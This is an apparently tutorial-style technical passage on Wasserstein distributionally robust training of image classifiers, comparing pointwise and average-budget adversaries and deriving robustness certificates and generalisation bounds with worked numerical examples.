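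For smooth losses, they proved that the error of this approximation is of order δ² when p is at least 2, and of order δ^p when p is between 1 and 2. The second rate is the best possible. For example, if all the data lie at 0 and the loss is z^1.5 for z ≥ 0, the slope at the data is zero, so the approximation gives no increase in loss. But an adversary with radius δ in the order-1.5 Wasserstein distance can raise the expected loss by δ^1.5.

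Kinks in the loss add an error for each example that the adversary can push across one. With the loss max(0, z), a clean point at −0.1 and a radius of 0.3, the formula predicts no gain, but the adversary gains 0.2. With the loss min(z, 1), a clean point at 0.9 and the same radius, it predicts a gain of 0.3, but the true gain is 0.1. If the data have a bounded density near the kinks, the share of examples within reach and the error on each are both proportional to δ, so the total error is again of order δ², apart from random variation between samples.

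Gao and colleagues apply this to a two-layer network of leaky ReLUs, whose slope for negative inputs is small and positive instead of zero. For d inputs, h hidden units and δ proportional to 1/√n, their bound on the error relative to the penalty is of order √(dh/n), up to logarithms. It is therefore informative only if there are many more examples than first-layer weights. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs per image, a network with 100 hidden units has 307,200 such weights, but there are only 50,000 training images. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. The theory also gives generalisation bounds that depend on the complexity of the slopes.

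Order 1 is different because a first-order formula may not exist. Gao and colleagues consider data spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a loss that is zero except near 1, where it rises steeply to 1. For one such loss, with a maximum slope of 20, the variation formula predicts a gain of 0.4 when the data can move an average distance of 0.02. The true gain is 0.167, because few points lie where the slope is steepest. Gao and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the true gain is at least a fixed fraction of the predicted gain.

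### What retraining gains against a weak adversary

The formulas above hold the model fixed. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, let it adapt to the adversary. For the order-2 distance, they proved that as δ increases from zero, the lowest achievable worst-case loss starts to rise from the clean minimum at a rate equal to the root mean square gradient of the model that performs best on clean data. If several models tie for best, the rate is the smallest among them.

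So when there is a single best clean model, retraining it against a weak adversary leaves the worst-case loss unchanged to first order. Suppose the clean loss near its minimum at θ₀ rises as a(θ − θ₀)²/2, and the root mean square gradient changes with θ at rate s. Robust training then shifts θ by about δs/a, which lowers the worst-case loss by only δ²s²/(2a). This supports the objection of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues that training with a very large γ differs little from ordinary training.

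The case of several equally good models may be more relevant to deep learning, since a large network can often fit its training data almost perfectly in many ways. Robust training favours the model with the smallest input gradients, which ordinary training does not explicitly do, and this can lower the worst-case loss in proportion to δ.

The next term in the expansion depends on curvature. Bartl and colleagues had an upper bound of this order, and Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, proved an exact formula. For an expected loss and the order-2 distance, the term is

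(δ²/2) E[g·Hg]/G

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. In the two-point example at ρ = 0.3125, the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss is 2.5 and the second-order term adds 0.3125, which gives the exact value of 2.8125. The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic, although the example does not meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a distribution in which no single point has positive weight, which rules out a finite training sample, and for an expected loss its curvature condition amounts to strong concavity.

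In a numerical example by Sauldubois, the first-order estimate was clearly off beyond a radius of 0.25, while the second-order estimate stayed close up to a larger radius. At a fixed γ, the second-order term is g·Hg/(2γ²), which raises the two-point estimate at γ = 3 from 1.667 to 1.806. The adversary therefore gains more where the loss curves upwards in the direction of the loss gradient.

### Linear regression, where the answer is exact

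With a linear model and squared error, one can compute the worst-case loss at any budget. Let rᵢ be the prediction error on example i and β the vector of coefficients. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, proved that for every order p from 2 to infinity, the worst-case loss is the largest value of

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖_*)²

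over non-negative distances tᵢ whose p-th powers average at most δ^p. In other words, the adversary moves each example whole and only chooses how to divide the budget. The two extreme orders give

- order 2: (root mean square error + δ‖β‖_*)²
- infinite order, or pointwise training: the average of (|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖_*)²

The order-2 Wasserstein loss and the pointwise adversarial loss both expand to the clean loss, plus δ²‖β‖_*², plus a third term that differs between them. This term is 2δ‖β‖_* times the root mean square error for order 2, and 2δ‖β‖_* times the mean absolute error for pointwise training. If distance is measured by the largest change to any input variable, the order-2 problem is the square-root Lasso, an established method that tends to set many coefficients to zero. For orders below 2, the worst-case loss is infinite because squared error grows faster than the transport cost.

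Stefansson and colleagues also bounded how far the fitted predictions are from the true linear relationship at the training inputs. If δ shrinks like 1/√n, the average squared difference falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and as fast as 1/n if few of the true coefficients are non-zero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. Neither result requires knowing how noisy the labels are to set δ. Simulations at orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity matched both rates. The bounds hardly depend on the order, so they give no reason to prefer an average budget to a fixed radius in linear regression. Stefansson and colleagues left open whether the choice matters in particular problems.

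A large enough δ makes β = 0 the best choice. If there are more input variables than training examples and the examples are linearly independent, then for small enough δ the best model fits the training data exactly and has the smallest ‖β‖_* of all models that do. In this case, robust training selects among models that fit the clean data equally well.

A fixed γ behaves differently in this case. With the half-squared Euclidean cost, the surrogate for each example is

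rᵢ² γ/(γ − 2‖β‖²)

as long as γ exceeds 2‖β‖². If the model fits every example exactly, this is zero however large ‖β‖ is, up to the limit of √(γ/2). A hard budget would still add δ²‖β‖². At a perfect fit the squared error has no slope, so an adversary who pays for every move stays put, while one with a free allowance uses all of it.

### Input gradients of trained models

For neural networks, the expansion predicts that WRM training reduces input gradients near the data. Sinha and colleagues tested this on MNIST with five models that all had at least 99% accuracy on clean images. One was trained normally, three were trained adversarially with a fixed radius, and one was trained with WRM. They attacked each model's test images with the same penalised adversary and measured the average squared distance the images moved. At a given weight on the attacker's penalty, this distance differed by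 orders of magnitude between the training methods. The WRM model had the smallest distance at nearly every weight.

The distance measures local stability because, at a given γ, each image moves in proportion to the loss's gradient at its destination. If the average squared distance is a hundred times smaller at the same γ, the root mean square gradient at the perturbed images is ten times smaller. The result fits the prediction well, but the test favours WRM because it measures almost exactly what WRM's penalty reduces. The test also covers only one easy data set and one small network.

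Training directly on a gradient penalty, with no inner search, also tests how much the first-order term explains. After mixed results in earlier work, *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported robustness competitive with standard adversarial training in a fraction of the training time. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalised the gradient norm on ImageNet and reached 52% robust accuracy, using 60% of the computation of the best adversarial training with three PGD steps, which reached 56%. The result depended on smooth activation functions, and the penalty works much less well with ReLUs. At the perturbation sizes tested, a good part of the robustness from adversarial training may therefore come from reducing gradients at the clean images.

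### Large budgets and flat regions

The approximation gets worse as the adversary gets stronger. In the two-point example, at γ = 1.5, it gives 2.08, while the exact average surrogate is 3.75. At γ = 1, it gives 2.5, but the exact value is infinite.

The first-order formula fails more seriously when the loss is flat at the data and steep a short distance away. Take the loss log(1 + exp(−20x)) with a clean point at x = 0.5. The model is confident and correct there, so the gradient's magnitude is only about 0.0009. At γ = 10, the formula predicts a gain of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. But the adversary can move the point to −1.5, where the loss is 30 and the penalty is 20, so the surrogate is 10.

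Here γ is far below L_zz = 100, so the penalised loss has two peaks. Gradient ascent from the clean point stops at the nearer peak after moving about 0.0001. WRM's inner search would therefore miss the attack too, and the 2018 stability test would record a tiny perturbation for a model that is easy to fool. Starting the search from several distant points would expose the second peak.

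## Pointwise and average budgets: how the two kinds of robust training are related

A fixed radius and an average budget both limit a Wasserstein distance, differing only in the order of that distance. We can therefore work out exactly when one kind of robustness implies the other, and why two adversaries with budgets of the same size do different amounts of damage.

### A fixed radius as a Wasserstein ball

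As the order p of a Wasserstein distance grows, the longest moves dominate the average, and in the limit only the longest one counts:

W_∞(P, Q) = inf over couplings M of the largest distance ‖X − X′‖ that occurs under M

"Largest" ignores moves with total probability zero, and a plan that changes labels has infinite length. If Q is the clean distribution, then

sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] : W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε } = E_Q[ max { ℓ(θ; x′, Y) : ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε } ]

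The right-hand side is the loss that pointwise adversarial training minimises. Staib and Jegelka stated this equality, and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for losses that are continuous or take only finitely many values.

The proof has two parts. First, moving each clean example to the worst point within ε of it moves no mass further than ε, so the adversary may choose the resulting distribution, whose expected loss is the average of the pointwise maxima. Second, if P is any distribution within order-infinity distance ε of Q, some plan turns Q into P without moving any mass further than ε (a limiting argument supplies one if the infimum is not obviously attained). The loss at each destination is then at most the pointwise maximum around its starting point, and averaging over the plan shows that the expected loss under P is at most the right-hand side.

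As in the duality proof, the worst points must form a measurable function of the clean ones. *Adversarial flows* (2024) constructs the worst distribution from such a function, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) shows that such a function exists when the loss is the error count. The formula contains no γ because each example has its own budget, so moving one does not reduce how far the others can move.

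Finite orders lie in between. For small budgets, the best attack at order p moves each example a distance proportional to the size of its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1). An example with twice the gradient moves 2 times as far at order 2, 1.41 times as far at order 3, 1.12 times as far at order 7 and no further at infinite order. Staib and Jegelka trained digit classifiers at orders 2, 3, 4 and 7 and recorded how much movement their algorithm assigned to each image. As the order rose, these amounts clustered around the overall budget of 0.1, and the trained models behaved more like pointwise ones.

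Bai, Jiang and colleagues turned the same rule into an attack in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023). Each step moves an image according to its gradient raised to this power, then brings the whole data set back within the budget. At infinite order, with a limit on each pixel, the attack is exactly the fast gradient sign method if it takes one step and PGD if it takes several.

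### When a bound for one adversary covers the other

In any transport plan, the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distances is at most the longest distance. So W_p never exceeds W_∞, and an adversary with an order-p budget of ε can choose every distribution that an adversary with radius ε can choose. Therefore

pointwise worst-case loss at radius ε ≤ worst-case loss at average budget ε

With the half-squared cost, the transport budget matching a pointwise radius ε is ρ = ε²/2. Any upper bound on the expected loss under the average-budget adversary then also holds for the pointwise adversary.

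Sinha and colleagues combined this inequality with the duality formula to bound the pointwise loss on a test set by the average surrogate plus γε²/2, for any γ. The bound also holds for each example separately. A move of length at most ε costs at most ε²/2, so

max { ℓ(θ; x′, y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε } ≤ φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γε²/2

In the two-point example at γ = 3 and ε = 0.7906, the bound is 1.688 for the point at 1, where the true maximum is 1.603, and 3.938 for the point at 2, where the true maximum is 3.894. The surrogate can therefore protect a single input, not only an average, provided that the search used to compute it finds the true maximum.

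The converse fails badly. Suppose every example lies 1.01ε from the decision boundary. A pointwise adversary with radius ε causes no errors, but an adversary with an order-2 Wasserstein budget of ε can push 98% of the probability mass over the boundary and leave the rest in place, because the mean squared displacement needed, 0.98 × 1.01²ε², is just under ε².

A pointwise bound at a larger radius gives some protection against an average-budget attack. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that if the data shift by an average distance μ, the error rate is at most the pointwise error rate at radius R plus μ/R. This is because at most a fraction μ/R of the probability mass can move further than R, and the pointwise bound covers the rest even if the model gets all of that fraction wrong. For an order-2 budget of size δ, the same reasoning gives an extra term of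 δ²/R² instead. A model with 20% pointwise error at R = 3δ therefore has at most about 31% error under the average-budget attack.

### The same budget, spent differently

In the two-point example with loss z²/2, the average-budget adversary uses a budget of 0.3125 to move the points at 1 and 2 by 0.5 and 1, which gives an average loss of 2.8125. The same budget corresponds to a fixed radius of √0.625, or about 0.7906. The pointwise adversary moves both points by this distance, to 1.791 and 2.791, and gets a lower average loss of 2.748.

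Moving a point at z by a distance t raises its loss by zt + t²/2. The average of t²/2 is 0.3125 for both adversaries, so they differ only in the average of zt, the slope times the distance. That average is 1.5 × 0.7906 = 1.186 for equal moves and (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 for unequal ones. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the root mean square slope times the root mean square distance, and it reaches that limit only when the distances are proportional to the slopes. The pointwise adversary raises the average loss less because it moves the flatter point too far and the steeper one not far enough.

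The gap is small here because the slopes are similar. It can be much larger when the adversary is trying to cause errors, because a move that stops short of the decision boundary causes none. The following table shows four equally weighted images under a pointwise radius of 0.5 and an average budget of 0.5.

| Image | Distance to the boundary | Result at fixed radius 0.5 | Move under the average budget | Result |
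|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Already misclassified | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |
| B | 0.6 | Right | 0.6 | Wrong |
| C | 0.8 | Right | 0.8 | Wrong |
| D | 3 | Right | 0 | Right |

The squared moves average (0.36 + 0.64)/4 = 0.25, which is 0.5², so the attack uses its whole budget. It causes 75% error, compared with 25% for the fixed radius. It does not move image A, which is already wrong, or image D, which would require nine times the entire budget. A pointwise adversary has the same allowance for A and D but cannot transfer it to B and C.

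Whether an attack saves budget in this way depends on the loss it maximises. With the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer, the magnitude of the slope is 0.993 at m = −5 and 0.0067 at m = 5. At the same large γ, a penalised adversary would therefore move the badly misclassified example about 148 times as far as the confidently correct one. This means WRM with the usual classification loss can use much of its budget on examples the model already misclassifies.

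For this reason, Bai and colleagues (2023) attacked with a loss that rises as a correctly classified image approaches the decision boundary and is zero once the model misclassifies it. This loss is useless for updating the model, because it gives no gradient for misclassified images, which are the ones the model most needs to learn. In their later training method, they used this loss to find perturbations and updated the parameters with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

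### PGD training, TRADES and MART in one framework

Many pointwise methods add other terms to the worst-case loss. TRADES trains on the clean loss plus β times the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the clean image and for any perturbed image within ε. MART multiplies that divergence by one minus the probability of the correct label, so that images the model gets wrong get more weight. Its clean loss also penalises the highest probability given to any wrong label.

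These methods do not fit the distributional problem as it stands. Its expected loss depends only on where the mass arrives, whereas TRADES and MART compare the destination with the starting point. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, solved this by storing each image twice. An example becomes (x, x, y), and the adversary turns it into (x′, x″, y′) at a cost of

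distance from x to x′, plus ∞ if x″ ≠ x, plus ∞ if y′ ≠ y

The adversary can therefore change only the first copy, and the second preserves the clean image for comparison. Each training method then corresponds to a different loss on the triple.

| Method | Term for the clean copy x″ | Term involving the perturbed copy x′, multiplied by β |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
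| TRADES | Cross-entropy | Divergence between the two predictions |
| MART | Cross-entropy plus a penalty on the likeliest wrong label | The same divergence, times one minus the probability of the correct label |

To recover the fixed radius, Bui and colleagues made the cost of changing the first copy infinite beyond ε and left it equal to the distance within ε. With g for the loss on the triple, c̃ for this cost and λ for the multiplier, the duality formula at budget ε is

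inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[ sup over x′ of (g(x′, x, y) − λc̃(x′, x)) ] }

Every allowed move has a transport cost of at most ε, so λε is at least as large as the penalty for the move. The expression is therefore no smaller than the pointwise worst case for any positive λ. As λ falls to zero, so do λε and the penalty, and the expression approaches the pointwise worst case. Bui and colleagues had to extend the duality formula to allow infinite transport costs, a case that the general proof by Zhang and colleagues also covers.

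The equivalence is correct, but it comes entirely from the infinite cost of moving a point beyond the radius. Every move with a finite cost has a cost of at most ε, so the average cannot exceed ε either, and the average budget adds no further constraint. Birrell and Shen use a simpler cost function with the same effect, which is zero inside the radius and infinite outside it.

The match with MART is also inexact. MART chooses the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy, then trains on the divergence at that perturbation. The framework uses the divergence for both steps, so it covers a close variant of MART.

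The framework is more useful for building new methods. For example, Bai and colleagues kept the TRADES loss but replaced the order-infinity Wasserstein constraint with an order-2 one to get a version of TRADES with an average budget.

### Soft radii

Once the radius is part of the cost, one can soften it. Bui and colleagues let a perturbation leave the radius at a higher price. If d is the distance moved, their soft cost is

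d when d < ε, and ε + (d − ε)/τ when d ≥ ε

The smaller τ is, the closer this comes to a hard limit. They recommended setting τ to twice the attack's step size. For CIFAR-10 that makes τ = 4/255, so each unit of distance beyond the radius is penalised about 64 times as heavily as a unit inside it.

Birrell and Shen, who proved the first generalisation bounds for soft-radius costs, studied a version that charges nothing inside the radius and ψ(d − ε) outside it, where ψ is a chosen penalty function. Suppose that ψ(t) = t²/2 and the loss is linear with slope G. The adversary then moves by ε + G/λ and gains

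εG + G²/(2λ)

For the loss wx, the adversary's gain is ε|w| + w²/(2λ). The first term is the pointwise adversary's gain and the second is the gain under WRM's penalty. Setting ε = 0 gives WRM, and letting λ grow without limit gives pointwise training. Softening the radius lets the adversary move points further than ε, but the objective is still not smooth, because the slope of the gain jumps by 2ε at w = 0.

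Unlike WRM, the method of Bui and colleagues adjusts λ during training. After each batch, it raises λ if the average transport cost of the perturbations exceeds ε and lowers it if the average is below ε. A change to one image can therefore affect the penalty on perturbing the others, whereas a fixed γ removes this link between examples.

It is unclear how much this link matters in practice. Bui and colleagues reported that λ tended to fall to zero because the average distance generally stayed below ε. At λ = 0 the soft cost disappears, and only the number and size of the ascent steps limit the perturbation. Yet after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, 77.9% of pixel changes lay beyond the radius, and all were within 10% of it. The largest change averaged 0.034, above the radius of 0.031, which should have pushed λ up. The larger perturbations do not fully explain the method's higher robustness, since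 PGD training with the radius raised to 0.034 recovered only part of the gain.

### The case for each threat model

A fixed radius suits an attacker who alters one input at a time. Someone who doctors a single photograph to get past a filter can't make a larger change just because other people's photographs are unaltered. A fixed radius also lets a developer check, for each input, whether any change within ε alters the model's answer. The overall error rate is still an average, so some inputs may be unsafe, but the developer can say which inputs passed the check.

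The average budget describes a change in the population. A new camera or a new group of users may alter some inputs a great deal and others hardly at all, without anyone knowing in advance which. The average budget also fits an attacker who controls many inputs and cares only about the total alteration. Such an attacker needs to know a lot, and Bai and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution. If the loss is smooth, a large enough penalty on the average transport cost also keeps the training objective smooth.

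The main objection to an average budget is that a small average can hide large changes to a few inputs. In the MNIST experiments of Sinha and colleagues, the average Euclidean length of an image was 9.21. An adversary who blanked one such image in every hundred and left the others alone would use a root mean square distance of only 0.92. The theory assumes that the label stays correct, so the model would have to recognise a digit that is no longer there. Under a pointwise budget of 0.92, no image could change that much.

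The average-budget adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise adversary at the same size, but training against it can produce a model that is less robust to pointwise attacks. This is consistent with the containment inequality, which compares two losses of one model, whereas training on each loss produces a different model. Staib and Jegelka found that a pointwise-trained model did best under a pointwise attack. They suggested that either their distributional algorithm had not found the optimum, or the distributional model had a higher pointwise loss in exchange for robustness to the stronger adversary.

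Bai and colleagues argue that users will probably want both kinds of robustness. They wrote down an objective that includes a weighted sum of the two worst-case terms, but left it for later work because of the computation required. Instead, they took models with good pointwise robustness and trained them a little further against an average-budget adversary.

### Converting γ into a comparable ε

Comparing WRM with pointwise training requires choosing a radius for the pointwise methods. With the half-squared cost, the budget ρ̂ₙ that Sinha and colleagues measured after WRM training gives a radius of √(2ρ̂ₙ), the root mean square distance moved. This matches the size of the two budgets, but other choices are also reasonable. The table below shows four of them for the two-point example at γ = 3, where the average-budget adversary reaches a loss of 2.8125.

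| What the radius matches | ε | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance moved | 0.75 | 2.656 |
| Root mean square distance | 0.791 | 2.748 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.818 | 2.8125 |
| Longest move | 1 | 3.25 |

On a real data set, where a few examples may move much further than the rest, the choices can differ much more. The root mean square rule gives the pointwise method an adversary no stronger than WRM's, when both attack the final WRM model and both searches succeed. If WRM then looks more robust, part of the difference may come from having trained against a stronger adversary. If the pointwise model has higher clean accuracy, part of that difference may likewise come from having trained against a weaker one.

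The rule also makes the pointwise method's radius depend on how well WRM worked. The flatter WRM makes its own loss, the smaller the radius and the weaker the adversary that the pointwise method trains against. In the earlier example with loss θz²/2 and γ = 3, the converted radius is 0.791 if training ends at θ = 1 and 0.316 if it ends at θ = 0.5. A failed inner search also shrinks the radius, because perturbations that stop at a nearby local maximum make ρ̂ₙ too small.

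The attack used for testing can instead favour pointwise training. Bai and colleagues observed in 2023 that even the papers that justified their training methods with distributional threat models tested the resulting models with pointwise attacks. Such tests measure the robustness that pointwise training directly targets and leave out an attacker's ability to shift budget between images.

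## Bounds on worst-case loss for unseen data under the penalty

WRM lowers the average surrogate on the training examples, but a developer wants to know the loss under attack on unseen data. Sinha and colleagues proved a theorem that bounds the worst-case loss over all distributions near P₀, and another showing that the adversary's perturbations have about the same transport cost on new data as on the training set.

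### The certificate

Suppose that the loss always lies between −M and M, and that the developer fixes γ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the following holds for every θ and every budget ρ at once:

sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; zᵢ) + error

Nobody can compute the left side, because P₀ is unknown. Computing the first two terms on the right requires only the training set and the model. The error term depends on n, t and the variety of loss functions that the model can produce. Sinha and colleagues call the right side a certificate of robustness.

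The bound has to cover every θ because training chooses θ using the same data. For a θ chosen in advance, the sample average of the surrogate would almost certainly be close to its expected value. But training searches for a θ with a low sample average, and may find one whose average is low partly by luck.

### Proof in three steps

Applying the duality formula for a hard budget to P₀ shows that the worst-case loss is at most γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ(θ; Z)] for any γ. The remaining step is to compare the average of the surrogate φ_γ over P₀ with its average over the sample. This comparison does not depend on ρ, so the same error term applies to every budget.

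The second step shows that taking the surrogate never increases the largest gap between two losses. Let f and g be loss functions that differ by at most u at every input. For any clean example z₀ and any destination z,

f(z) − γc(z, z₀) ≤ g(z) − γc(z, z₀) + u ≤ (surrogate of g at z₀) + u

This holds for every z, so the surrogate of f exceeds that of g by at most u. Swapping f and g gives the same bound in the other direction. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) proves this as a lemma for every penalty weight. The surrogates are therefore no more varied than the losses they come from, even though the adversary may choose among infinitely many distributions.

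The third step measures that variety with a covering number. For a class of loss functions, N(u) is the smallest number of functions such that every loss in the class is within u of one of them at every input. For example, suppose a model has one parameter between 0 and 1, and the loss at any input changes by no more than the parameter does. The losses at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 then cover the class at u = 0.1, so N(0.1) is at most 5. With d such parameters, if the loss changes by no more than the largest change in any of them, a grid of 5^d points is enough, so the logarithm of the covering number grows at most in proportion to d.

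By the second step, a cover of the losses also gives a cover of the surrogates. For one fixed surrogate, Hoeffding's inequality says that the expected value exceeds the sample average by s or more with probability at most exp(−ns²/(2M²)). Adding up these probabilities over the N(u) functions in the cover, and allowing 2u for the distance from any other surrogate to the cover, gives

error ≤ 2u + M√(2(t + log N(u))/n)

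A finer argument combines covers at all radii and removes a logarithmic factor. With a concentration theorem that Le and Malick quote, it gives an error of

48 I/√n + 2M√(2t/n)

where I is the integral of √(log N(u)) over all u. (They count well-separated functions instead of covering functions, which makes little difference.) Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also uses covering numbers, for training with a hard budget.

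### The γ in the printed error term

The theorem as Sinha and colleagues printed it has a slightly different error:

b₁γ√(M/n) ∫₀¹ √(log N(Mu)) du + b₂M√(t/n)

where b₁ and b₂ are numerical constants. The factor γ in the first term does not come from their proof. The appendix notes that the surrogate lies between −M and M and then applies standard results, none of which involves γ. Their corollary for models with finitely many parameters has no γ either.

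A change of units confirms that γ does not belong in the printed first term. Rescaling pixel values from [0, 1] to [0, 255] multiplies every squared distance by 65,025, so γ must shrink by the same factor to keep the same adversary. The surrogates and the true error stay the same, but the printed first term also shrinks by that factor.

The √M also looks like a mistake. Doubling both the loss and γ doubles every surrogate, so the error must double too, which requires a factor of M. The corrected first term is b₁(M/√n) times the integral.

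The printed theorem is also stated for every γ at once, but the proof covers only a single γ. This doesn't matter for WRM with a γ fixed in advance. Someone who tries K values and picks one afterwards can replace t with t + log K, which adds about 3 for 20 values. Covering a continuous range takes more work. Le and Malick need such a result because a hard budget involves minimising over the penalty weight. For all weights γ above some positive minimum, they bound the gap between the two averages by γ times a constant over √n, where the constant depends on that minimum.

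### The budget where the certificate is tightest

For a fixed γ, the certificate without its error term is a straight line in ρ. As shown earlier, this line touches the curve of worst-case losses for the training sample at ρ̂ₙ, the budget that the training adversary used. At this ρ, the certificate equals the training loss under attack plus the statistical error. The developer may use ρ̂ₙ in the bound even though it depends on the data, because the bound holds for all ρ simultaneously.

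The certificate is valid but looser at other budgets. Recomputing the surrogate at another γ can tighten it without retraining the model. In the two-point example at ρ = 0.05, switching from γ = 3 to γ = 6 lowers the bound from 2.025 to 1.8, which equals the worst-case loss.

### The perturbation cost on new data

The second theorem compares ρ̂ₙ(θ) with the budget ρ₀(θ) that the same adversary would spend on P₀. It assumes that γ exceeds L_zz, that inputs have length at most M_z, and that the transport cost changes by at most L_c per unit of distance. The printed statement uses one letter for both the size of the deviation and the confidence level. The proof gives a cleaner version. The probability that ρ̂ₙ(θ) and ρ₀(θ) differ by s or more for some θ is at most

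2 N(Θ, r) exp(−ns²/(32B²)), with r = (γ − L_zz)s/(4L_c L_zθ)

Here B = L_c M_z, and N(Θ, r) is the number of parameter vectors needed to come within r of every permitted θ. With d parameters, log N(Θ, r) is at most d log(1 + diam(Θ)/r), so the difference is of order √(d/n) up to logarithmic factors.

Smoothness affects the bound through r. As shown earlier, when γ > L_zz the best destination moves by at most L_zθ/(γ − L_zz) for each unit of change in θ. The transport cost therefore changes by at most L_c times as much, so checking a finite grid of parameters is enough to bound it at all the others. The grid must become finer as γ approaches L_zz, but this affects the bound only logarithmically.

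Without smoothness, the budget the adversary uses can jump while the surrogate barely changes. The earlier classifier gets two equally weighted examples right, and a mistake has a loss of 1. With γ = 8, if pushing the first example over the boundary has a transport cost of 0.126, the adversary leaves it alone because the penalty of 1.008 exceeds the gain of 1. If a tiny change in θ lowers the transport cost to 0.124, the adversary moves the example. The average budget then jumps from 0 to 0.062, but the average surrogate rises only from 0 to 0.004. The second theorem's proof therefore needs γ > L_zz, while the first theorem's does not.

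A bound can hold without a smooth loss if the adversary's destinations are random. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) considers an adversary that draws each destination from Gaussian noise around the clean example, reweighted towards high losses. It bounds the difference in average transport cost at the rate 1/√n, with the smoothing strength in a denominator.

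Sinha and colleagues also conclude from their theorem that the budget ρ₀ is zero only if the loss has zero input gradient at almost every example, meaning that small input changes barely affect it. For any other model, the certificate covers a positive budget once n is large enough.

### Computing a valid certificate

The certificate holds for ReLU networks as well as smooth ones, provided it uses the true value of the surrogate. Le and Malick assume only that the losses are continuous, the set of inputs is bounded and the covering integral is finite. But a search that stops at a poor local maximum underestimates the surrogate, and the result may not be an upper bound.

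The earlier example with loss log(1 + exp(−20x)) shows that a certificate computed by gradient ascent can be too low. At γ = 10 and a clean point of 0.5, gradient ascent gives a surrogate value close to zero, although the true value is 10. With a budget of ρ = 0.01, this gives a certificate of about 0.1. An adversary can use that budget to move 2% of the weight to −0.5, where the loss is 10, and reach an average loss of 0.2.

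Above the concavity threshold, a search that stops where the penalised loss has a gradient of length g returns a value at most g²/(2(γ − L_zz)) below the true surrogate. Adding this amount to the computed value restores a valid certificate. For g = 0.1 and γ − L_zz = 1, the correction is 0.005. Calculating the correction requires an upper bound on L_zz, which checking curvature at the training points doesn't provide.

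Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) derive such a bound from the input noise described earlier in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*. For a loss between 0 and M and noise with standard deviation κ, they prove that the averaged loss has L_zz ≤ 2M/κ². With M = 1 and their preferred κ = 0.1, the bound is 200. They trained with γ from 0.25 to 5, or 0.5 to 10 under the half-squared cost. These values are all below 200, so the bound does not guarantee that their searches found the true surrogate.

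### The size of the statistical error

For a model with d parameters, the main part of the error is of order M√(d/n). With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, √(d/n) is about 4.5 before any constants, which makes the bound useless for a loss near 1. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 would take 100 million examples, and the constant of 48 in the explicit version would raise that number much further. The part that depends on the confidence level, 2M√(2t/n), is only about 0.02 at 95% confidence and M = 1.

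Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds may be too large for security-critical applications, because they depend on covering numbers and dimension. They left the error term out when they plotted the certificate for their artificial data and for MNIST. The plotted line lay above the worst-case loss measured on test data and nearly touched it around ρ̂ₙ. This is good evidence that the gap was small in those two experiments, but the theorem guarantees the bound only when the error term is included.

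On harder data the gap can be large. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with WRM. Under the WRM attack, its accuracy was 100% on the training set and 61% on the test set. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability of at most one half. The average test loss under attack was therefore at least 0.27. A certificate computed from training data without the error term would be hard to trust for a model like this.

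### Certificates from a test set

The duality formula holds for any distribution, including a set of test examples. Sinha and colleagues use this to avoid the statistical error. For every γ and ρ,

worst-case loss around the test set ≤ γρ + average surrogate on the test set

This inequality involves no probability, but on its own it covers only attacks on those particular examples.

The bound is easy to extend to new data if nobody used the test set for training or for choosing the model. θ is then independent of the test examples, so one application of Hoeffding's inequality replaces the covering argument. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 test examples and a fixed γ, the error at 95% confidence is about 0.012, however many parameters the model has. Allowing a choice among 20 values of γ raises the error to about 0.017.

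The same reasoning applies to the transport budget, which one can measure on held-out data without any smoothness assumption. The theorems for training data still explain why minimising the surrogate on a sample should work when there is plenty of data. But the test set gives a far better number for evaluating a finished network, and the remaining difficulty is computing the surrogate.

### Average loss and individual predictions

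All these certificates bound an average loss. A certified average cross-entropy of 0.1 implies an error rate of at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, under any attack within the budget, but doesn't identify which inputs the attack would affect. A certified average above 0.69 is consistent with every prediction being wrong.

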